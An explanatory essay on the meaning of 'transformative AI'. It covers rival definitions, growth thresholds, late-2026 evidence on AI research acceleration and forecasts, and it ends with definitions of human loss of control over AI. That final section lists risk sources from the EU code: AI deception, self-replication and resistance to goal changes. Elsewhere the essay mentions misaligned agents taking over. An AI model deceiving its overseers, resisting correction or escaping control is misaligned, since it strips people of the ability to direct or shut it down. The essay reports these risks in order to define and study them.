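# Transformative AI and the loss of human control: what the terms mean and how they are used in debates on existential risk

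## What is transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), defined the term this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Researchers in AI policy and economics adopted the term, partly because it lets them discuss very large consequences without first settling how closely machines will resemble human minds.

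Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect, but many writers use the term to signal that human control is ending. The economist Jakub Growiec, in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, calls its arrival a "filter" for civilisation, a threshold past which humanity either grows much faster or vanishes. The essay *Keep The Future Human* treats social upheaval from advanced AI, loss of control over it and the rise of an uncontrollable superintelligence as stages of a single process. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists four features that make AI likely to be highly transformative. Two of them concern how independently AI operates, namely that it can act without human intervention and that it might improve itself.

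Calling AI "transformative" does not settle whether it would bring loss of control (roughly, AI operating outside anyone's control, with no way back or only a ruinously costly one). Steam power remade whole economies, yet engineers could still start and stop the engines. These writers may still be right about what is coming. Growiec, for example, fears it for a reason separate from the definition. The theoretical problems of making AI friendly to people look hard to him, and he does not expect extra computing power to solve them.

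### Neighbouring terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Karnofsky quotes, covers any intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all areas of thought. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it more strictly, as AI that exceeds what groups of people working together can do across a very broad range of tasks. These terms describe what a system can do, whereas transformative AI, as the AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry points out, refers to effects on humanity's wellbeing through the economy, state power or international security.

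An AI system could be very capable without transforming society. *From AGI to ASI* allows that AGI might turn out to be a "normal technology", with consequences no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt without great disruption. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a dispute between "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. It treats whether AGI will transform society as a question that comes before whether the transformation would help or harm. The question of control comes later still, since people could keep or lose control in a transformed world.

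Official reports mostly use the term "general-purpose AI" instead of "AGI" or "transformative AI". Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 30 countries support, separates two subjects that the word "transformative" tends to merge. Its chapter on risks discusses loss of control under "malfunctions" and effects on the labour market under "systemic risks".

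Three more terms recur in these debates. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction. A misaligned system has goals or behaviour that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. An agent is not necessarily misaligned, and a misaligned system may be too weak to do much damage. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who fear that AI will cause such a catastrophe usually have in mind a misaligned and very capable agent, though AI could also cause one in other ways.

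By December 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. More than a billion people use AI. Methods for aligning and monitoring it remain imperfect. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites a figure from the research group Epoch AI that cumulative computing power for training and running the most advanced models doubles every six months, and a 2025 finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of tasks AI can reliably perform was doubling every seven months. The paper also cites several researchers who already class present-day models as AGI, meaning that they match or surpass people across a wide range of cognitive tasks,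 but it treats transformative AI as still to come. On that reading, the world has AGI but not yet transformative AI, which is possible only because the two terms are defined by different things.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky, writing for a funder deciding where its money could matter most, asked what the most significant developments in history were and whether anything now in prospect could compare. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions, both of which he thought had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. New technologies and ideas seem to have driven both, and people produced those by applying their intelligence. AI might therefore set off a third such change, either by outperforming people in so many jobs that the economy changes fundamentally, or by contributing so much to science and engineering that some other transformative technology arrives early.

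His rough definition is the one at the head of this section: AI that brings about a transition as significant as farming or industry, or more so. Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to judgement and added a detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI systems able to do everything that human scientists do, with no human help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
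- AI systems able to do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre, once it is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The year in the second description fixes the comparison to the work of 2016, so new occupations that grow up around AI do not change it. Readers can easily read too much into the word "unaided". Karnofsky used it to distinguish these systems from those that existed at the time. He remarked that AI able to do research alone might well not do so, because scientists working with it could make even faster progress.

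Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. If AI could do most of the jobs of 2016 at the going wage but governments everywhere forbade employers to use it, it would meet the detailed definition but not the rough one, because no transition would have followed. The second description is a test of ability and cost, and the first is partly a test of ability. So the term was not purely about effects even originally, and later writers have moved much further from defining it that way.

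The term "transformative AI" was coined to cover more than existing terms such as "AGI", "superintelligence" and "high-level machine intelligence", the last of which Karnofsky used for AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. He expected AI that fitted any of these terms to count as transformative, but he could also imagine AI that fitted none of them and still changed the world because it was better than people in a few very important areas. For example, a system might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and so speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, while being useless at most other work. Another might make masses of surveillance data so easy to interpret that the power of states changed, although he thought whether it counted as transformative would depend on its effects.

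He gave two reasons for including such cases. First, their benefits and risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. Second, his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years relied on there being many possible paths to it, not all of which required machines to replicate most of what human brains do. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* puts more emphasis on this variety, and considers whether AI will first have a major impact through economic growth, faster science, changes in how people predict and coordinate, or shifts in power and influence.

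Neither definition mentions control. Karnofsky expressly left risks out of the post to discuss them elsewhere. The closest he came is the word "unaided", but a machine could work without help and still be under human control, just as a builder who puts up a house alone still answers to whoever is paying for it. If anything, the third description points toward people keeping control of AI. A government that used AI to watch every citizen might bring about a transition as large as the industrial revolution while keeping firm control of its machines. Most people in that country would have lost a great deal of control over their lives to other people, not to AI.

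### How large a change

In the experience of Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) partly attributed this to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a similar-sounding phrase that typically refers to something much smaller. To show the magnitude he had in mind, he charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more during the first industrial revolution than during any other event on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

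The measures come from a longer personal project, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), in which Muehlhauser looked for data going back to 1000 BCE. He chose life expectancy at birth, economic output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy captured per person per day, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. He used war-making capacity as a stand-in for technological power in general, reasoning that a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods there, and that historians have unusually good records of wars.

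Before the industrial revolution, average life expectancy across the world may have varied by about five years. Its highest point between the industrial revolution and 2000 was about 36 years above its earlier peak. Output per head was between roughly 90 and 200 dollars (at 1990 values) from ancient times until 1800, and had reached 6,539 dollars by 2000. Muehlhauser thought that, by this standard, even a universal cure for cancer would probably matter far less than AI able to automate most human labour.

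He acknowledged that the chart has gaps. He found no usable long-run data on how satisfied people felt or how well they got on with one another, and his figures for energy and war-making capacity cover only the leading regions of the West and the East. He also thought it quite plausible that the industrial revolution was not the main cause of the break in the curves. These limitations do little to undermine the chart's purpose, which was to show how big the break was.

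Muehlhauser uses energy, war-making capacity and democracy to measure empowerment, meaning people's power to live the kind of life they want. By these measures, the Industrial Revolution, the yardstick for transformative AI, greatly increased human power. The next transition on that scale may not, which matters for the question of control. Muehlhauser also asked how severe a catastrophe would have to be to count as transformative in the negative direction, so the term covers changes for the worse as well as for the better.

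In a footnote to the 2019 note, he added that he did not necessarily expect the full impact of AI to arrive within the next few decades. He thought there was a decent chance that developments in those decades would more or less lock it in, just as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to happen. On this view, AI could become transformative some time before its effects appear in the statistics.

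### Other definitions

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, set a lower threshold. His research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". In a footnote, he reserved "revolutionary" for changes on the scale of farming or industry and used "transformative" for intermediate changes, above the mundane reorganisation of industries. He acknowledged that a broader term might distract people from the largest impacts. But he thought it would connect his field to the wider conversation about AI, most of which was not about revolutions. He also thought it would keep researchers alert to changes that start small, since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

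Dafoe's definition includes power, but power can shift in many ways, not all of which involve humans losing control to AI. He named four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: AI systems "not fully aligned with human values", totalitarian rule that AI makes robust, war between great powers, and a slow erosion of values as competition forces everyone to give up what they care about to keep pace. In the totalitarian case, control passes from the public to elites, and above all to leaders.

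Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) defines the term differently. It places AI on a scale from narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which only plays Go, to superintelligent AGI. Transformative AI is in the middle, leaning towards AGI, because it can go beyond a single narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. This definition depends on ability alone, and it classifies cases quite differently from Karnofsky's. Karnofsky's definition would include a narrow surveillance technology that upended world politics, and very likely a superintelligence, while Horowitz's excludes both.

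A year later, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe returned to something close to the original meaning, with advanced AI whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Their wording no longer mentions farming, and "may" means that such impacts need only be possible. Their main work together, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), was a survey of 2,000 American adults. Its questions about the future used the term high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each. This definition specified only a level of ability, and Zhang and Dafoe asked separately how good or bad the outcome would be. Twelve per cent of respondents expected it to be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction, and 5% expected it to be extremely good.

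More recent definitions focus further on what AI can do, and some set a higher threshold. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe transformative AI as eventually able to outperform people in all economically valuable tasks and to automate labour fully. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* uses nearly the same test. Both set a higher bar than Karnofsky, who required AI to be able to do work accounting for most jobs or half of wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers. Open Philanthropy's own usage has become looser. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically alter the course of civilisation, which brings back the comparison with human minds that Karnofsky had deliberately left out. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,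 avoids the term. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes instead of "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and says that his concerns for civilisation begin at this level.

This drift probably explains much of the confusion. If "transformative" means a cheap way to interpret camera footage around the clock, hardly anyone would infer that machines are about to take over. If it means AI that does every job better than any person, people would infer this much more readily, because it is hard to say what humans would still be needed for. But a takeover doesn't follow from the definition. Growiec and Prettner use the same definition of transformative AI for scenarios that range from human extinction after a misaligned AI takes over to unprecedented abundance.

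### Levels of transformation and irreversible change

In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone tried to clarify the term. They complained that authors were often ambiguous about what they considered transformative, or meant a different size of change from earlier authors. Some had in mind a change like the one electricity brought, others one like the industrial revolution, and some thought the AI of the day was already transforming society. The first version of the paper distinguished two levels of transformative change, and a later revision distinguishes three.

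They found that the historical examples all involve change that people cannot practically reverse, and they define transformative change as practically irreversible change in certain trajectories of human life and progress. Its breadth depends on how many aspects of life it affects, and its extremity depends on its magnitude for its time. For example, nuclear weapons permanently altered warfare but left much of ordinary life unchanged. Electricity altered almost everything, but without the kind of jump in measures of human wellbeing that followed the industrial revolution.

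| Level | Change it could bring about | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Widespread AI surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life and society | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Automated decision-making across many industries; practical use of machines through ordinary language |
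| Radically transformative AI | Change of that breadth, extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends that seemed permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

What Karnofsky called transformative AI is therefore radically transformative AI in this scheme. All three levels refer to the potential for change, because nobody can be certain in advance what a given system will lead to. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of AI that already existed could be enough to reach the lowest level. They also thought the top level was possible without fully human-level intelligence, since many separate AI services might together cover most of the work.

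The boundaries between the levels are less clear than a table suggests, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise several of the difficulties. Surveillance might affect more than its own domain if it led to an authoritarian government that nobody could remove, and whether it does depends more on politics than on technology. No single invention clearly produced a radical transformation by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so together, although AI may be unusual as a method that produces a whole cluster. It is also unclear whether the levels come in order. Steam power and the domestication of plants came before the revolutions they helped to start, which suggests that there might be a period of warning. But nuclear weapons did not lead to anything broader, at least not directly, and a sudden advance might skip the lower levels.

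Irreversibility is the closest topic to control in this literature on definitions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tie it to lock-in, which happens when a technology becomes so widely used for some purpose that changing course is extremely difficult or perhaps impossible. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard, patented for typewriters in 1878, which is very unlikely to change even though people now commonly consider it a poor arrangement of keys. They use "lock-in" without judging whether the path is good.

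A change can be practically irreversible without causing a loss of control, which would take away people's ability to direct what happens next. Typists cannot escape QWERTY but still decide what to type, and governments cannot return to a world without nuclear weapons but still decide whether to launch them. A loss of control that no one could undo would be a practically irreversible change, so any AI that could cause it would be at least narrowly transformative by this criterion. However, an AI can be narrowly transformative without being able to cause a loss of control.

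Whether a condition is permanent also depends on the tools people have. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that radically transformative AI might undo conditions that had seemed fixed, such as the inequalities that colonialism left between nations, or might equally entrench them. In their view, the outcome would depend on how people manage the AI, which assumes that people are still able to manage it.

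## How would anyone tell that AI had become transformative, and when is that expected?

Comparing AI with the industrial revolution indicates how large a change would count as transformative, but it does not specify which statistics to check. Several researchers have therefore replaced the comparison with a number, usually a rate of economic growth. Muehlhauser's figures for output per person imply average growth of at least 1.7% a year in the two centuries after 1800, compared with almost none before. A second change of that kind ought to be visible in growth statistics too.

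### Growth and productivity thresholds

In *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, defined AI as transformative if it made the world economy grow ten times as fast, at about 30% a year instead of about 3%. Cotra needed a definition precise enough to put a date on. According to Open Philanthropy, the report estimates how much computing power it would take to train a model able to automate the hardest and most impactful human work, then considers when better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets would make that affordable.

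Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson used the same threshold, 30% a year, for "explosive" growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The richest countries have grown by about 2% a year since 1900. According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson found it plausible that growth could be ten times faster by 2100 if AI became able to replace workers in most jobs.

An economy growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, so small differences in growth rate soon become large differences in size.

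| Annual growth | Example | Years to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Rich countries since 1900 | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | The world economy, roughly | 23 | 1.3 |
| 20% | Ten times the rich-country rate | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Over the twelve years a child spends at school, an economy growing 3% a year becomes about 40% larger, while one growing 30% a year becomes 23 times as large.

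Economists who later adopted the term chose a much lower bar. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "grand challenges" for the profession. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. AI might do this through new goods and production processes, much more abundant thinking, or new kinds of organisation.

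RAND, an American research organisation, divides growth in output per hour into improvements in the quality of labour, increases in capital per worker, and a residual, which is growth in total factor productivity. If that residual has historically averaged 1% a year, a round number near the American record, transformative AI would mean 3% to 5%. In the standard growth model, with capital earning about a third of all income, output per worker eventually grows one and a half times as fast as total factor productivity. It would therefore grow by about 4.5% to 7.5% a year, doubling every 10 to 16 years. Such growth would be fast for a rich country, but it is at most a quarter of Davidson's figure. Two people who disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035 may only be using different thresholds.

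Economic statistics also have gaps. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on what GDP misses. GDP barely counts free digital goods or improvements in services that AI tailors to each customer. AI might therefore change people's lives a good deal before it changed measured output.

### Ability and effect

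Tests for transformative AI can measure its effects or its abilities. Growth and productivity thresholds are tests of effect because they measure what has changed. Karnofsky's description of AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 is a test of ability because it concerns what AI could do if people put it to work.

AI could pass a test of ability years before it passed a test of effect. Suppose a company releases a system that can do a bookkeeper's entire job for less than a bookkeeper's salary. The system has the ability on the day of release, but its effect can be measured only after firms have bought it, connected it to their records and decided who answers for its mistakes, and statisticians have gathered the data. Firms may even look less productive at first. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and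 Chad Syverson, in which firms spend heavily on reorganising around a new technology before any measured gain appears, and this investment is initially missing from the statistics.

Such a gap seems to exist now. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, wrote in November 2026 that the abilities of AI agents had grown exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged". Imas and two colleagues partly explain this by distinguishing competence at individual skills, such as coding, from the ability of many agents to work together, which most benchmarks do not track. They expect AI to affect wages before employment or market structure, so anyone watching only the unemployment rate might miss its early effects.

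Growth figures could also overstate AI's effect. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside them ever replaces a worker, so an investment boom could speed up growth before AI had automated much. A convincing test would have to show that the growth came from the work AI does rather than from spending on data centres.

### Karnofsky's definition applied to late 2026

AI needs to fit only one of Karnofsky's three descriptions, which concern scientific research, jobs, and technologies with AI at their centre.

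AI has clearly met part of the scientific research criterion, which requires it to do, unaided, everything that scientists do in developing some transformative technology. It is rapidly solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics, as Hall and Myers (2026) remark in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* But these results are proofs rather than technologies, and people had already identified the famous open problems as worth solving.

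*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured whether AI can direct experiments in AI research. It used eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a model or making it resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested could describe experiments and interpret the results, but the same separate coding agent always wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not be mistaken for good judgement. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same coding agent and the same 40 hours on a single AI chip. The best human attempt became the standard, and an AI that matched it with half the computing time would earn a multiplier of 2.

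Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $280 on average, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent leap is mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

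Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to sort 540 of the submissions by originality. It found none with a component new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions contained none either. Forty hours on one chip probably leaves little room for anyone to invent something new. The AI showed a more telling weakness when the researchers withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, so that it had to devise its own measure of progress. The multipliers of both models they tried roughly halved, although with only four problems this could be chance.

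TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which is a large part of being a scientist. Hall and Myers tested that choice in political science by comparing AI models' proposals with the published work of a leading scholar. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. So AI can do many of a scientist's tasks, sometimes better than experts, but the evidence does not show that it can do all of them unaided. Karnofsky's wording also requires that people "ultimately" credit the resulting technology with driving the transition, and nobody can confirm that until the transition has happened.

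No one has shown that AI meets the jobs criterion. To meet it, AI would have to be able to do the work of most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or work that earned more than half of the world's wages that year, at about the cost of employing people. Many of those jobs were on farms and building sites, and in kitchens, shops and hospitals, where software alone cannot do the work. The wage version is easier to meet because office work pays better than most manual work, but whether AI meets it is uncertain, since no study has measured what share of 2016 wages AI could now earn.

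The available labour-market figures mostly describe exposure to AI or possible futures. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, as summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, count 7.2 million American workers who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), starts from an economy in which labour receives 60% of income. Even in its extreme scenario, AI performs slightly less than half of today's cognitive work by 2030. These figures concern how much AI is used, and what it can do could be well ahead of that, but they do not describe an economy in which machines already do most paid work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also calls AI's economic impact disappointing outside narrow applications such as coding and telemarketing.

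The description of transformative AI that concerns technologies with AI at their centre has not yet been met. Karnofsky's examples were surveillance and autonomous weapons, and neither has driven a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The one serious candidate is AI that improves AI. It belongs under this description because the description about research concerns AI that develops some *other* technology.

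METR spent 11 weeks studying the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

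A small experiment supports this. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), two METR researchers randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Anthropic model and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task, but the speed-up is relative to an earlier generation of AI rather than to working without AI.

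It is doubtful that any of this has reached the wider economy. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, estimates that US productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. It thinks the timing is evidence against AI being the sole original cause, because growth sped up when investment in AI was still small and just after the pandemic had disrupted jobs and businesses. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes Brynjolfsson's long-standing bet with the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s. Brynjolfsson could win by a wide margin even if the economy remained far below any threshold for transformative AI.

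### The dispute over explosive growth

Many economists doubt that growth of 20% or 30% a year is possible even with extremely capable AI, mainly because of bottlenecks. Suppose AI could instantly do 90% of the work of developing a drug, measured by time. If the remaining 10%, such as trials in patients, took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. If AI did half the work, the process would at most double in speed. Benjamin Jones, whose paper Agrawal and colleagues summarise, finds such bottlenecks in physical experiments, regulatory approval and adoption by people. Jones concludes that AI covering a broad range of tasks would matter more than AI with superhuman ability at a few.

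Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu reaches some of the lowest estimates by adding up the savings AI might bring task by task. You On AI Field Guide's *The Economics of Transformative AI* gives his figure as a gain in total factor productivity of 0.53% to 0.66% over a decade, or about 0.06% a year. The threshold in the 2025 research agenda would require roughly 2 to 4 extra percentage points every year. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes Acemoglu's figure as a near-term estimate, so it is weak evidence about AI that could do nearly all work. Acemoglu also warns that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains.

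The usual reply is that full automation would remove the limit set by the supply of workers. Adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings diminishing returns. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, output would instead be proportional to capital. Growth would equal *sA* − *δ*, where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *A* is the yearly output from each unit of capital, and *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out. If people reinvested half of output, machines produced output worth two thirds of their cost each year, and 5% of capital wore out annually, the economy would grow by 28% a year. With a quarter reinvested and machines that produced a third of their cost, which is closer to existing economies, it would grow by only 3%. Explosive growth therefore requires both full automation and machines that are quick and cheap to make.

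Growiec and Prettner think computing hardware might meet that condition, because the number of computers per person can grow, unlike the number of human brains per person. They expect growth to rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20% to 30% a year. They acknowledge that energy supply, electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could slow the process.

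AI's effect on economic growth depends heavily on which activities it automates. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This is a reason not to infer an economic explosion directly from METR's findings at Anthropic. Korinek, who now also leads research at Anthropic, nevertheless warns that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion of growth within three years, as Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

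Bottlenecks may also loosen as AI improves. A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out does not need to run it. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, the best model's error was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the lowest that random variation allows. Such experiments are unusually tidy, though, and regulators will not accept a prediction in place of a clinical trial.

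The bottleneck argument seems the stronger one for the first years after AI can do most office work, because trials, factories and power stations will still take time. It is weaker for an economy in which machines also do the physical work. Economists can agree on the need to prepare without settling this question. Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that 15 Nobel laureates support a call for governments and technology leaders to create policies and institutions for the economic effects of AI.

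### Forecasts and the events they date

In 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The forecast used the detailed definition, under which AI able to do most of the jobs of 2016 would count even if economic growth stayed at 3%. He was only moderately confident in the 10% figure, and highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He based the estimate largely on undocumented conversations, many of them with three technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic.

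The most striking recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, date two events:

- A "superhuman AI researcher" arrives roughly when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. All the forecasters expect this in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.
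- "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. They put the chance of this before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Both are tests of what AI can do. AI that could automate all white-collar work at a reasonable price would very probably meet the wage version of Karnofsky's jobs description, but neither event requires faster economic growth.

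The group had changed its mind quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected rapid progress soonest, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's study of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the group's change of mind. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, or about 80% of a doubling in proportional terms (2 to the power 0.8). Even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

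They then tried several methods. Extending recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and doing the same with AI workers' own reports of how much the tools help them gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, and later dates when the runs also had to show a smaller speed-up in May. Several of these methods depend on the same estimate from one company, so their results are not fully independent. If the true speed-up were near the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

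Other people revised their views in the same weeks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, but notes that there are also many sceptics. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's earlier model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that research at the largest companies improves as quickly as work on small, easily scored problems.

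The record of past forecasts gives some reason to take early dates seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Forecasters with the best records on world politics underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But the AI Futures Project predicted faster progress than occurred. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

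These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do. The nearest equivalent for its economic effects is a set of scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, which run to 2030 and are not predictions. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, the economy grows by 15% a year, doubling in five years, while labour's share of income falls to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues call these effects transformative, although the growth rate is half of Davidson's threshold. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fit a scenario between the two, with GDP rising by 8% and cognitive employment falling by 4% by 2030.

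## What does it mean for humans to lose control of AI?

Those forecasts give dates for abilities and economic effects, not for a loss of human control. To forecast that, people would first have to choose a definition, because governments, scientists and companies use the phrase for very different events. Its meaning also varies across other industries. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that "loss of control" can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation, and someone gaining unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity.

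*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies a method from safety engineering to AI. Under this method, people lose control of a system whenever it operates outside its safe limits, even if they regain control a second later. Several definitions written for AI reserve "loss of control" for cases in which people cannot regain control, or can do so only at enormous cost. People lose control of AI fairly often by the engineering definition, but apparently never have by the stricter ones.

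### Six definitions

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, describes loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first half of this wording but replaces the second with a requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

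The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, stays close to the older wording. Its 2026 edition describes advanced AI systems that come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides companies in following the EU's AI Act, is broader. It covers the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. It lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in goals, and AI that creates or improves other AI by itself.

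A 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness defines loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

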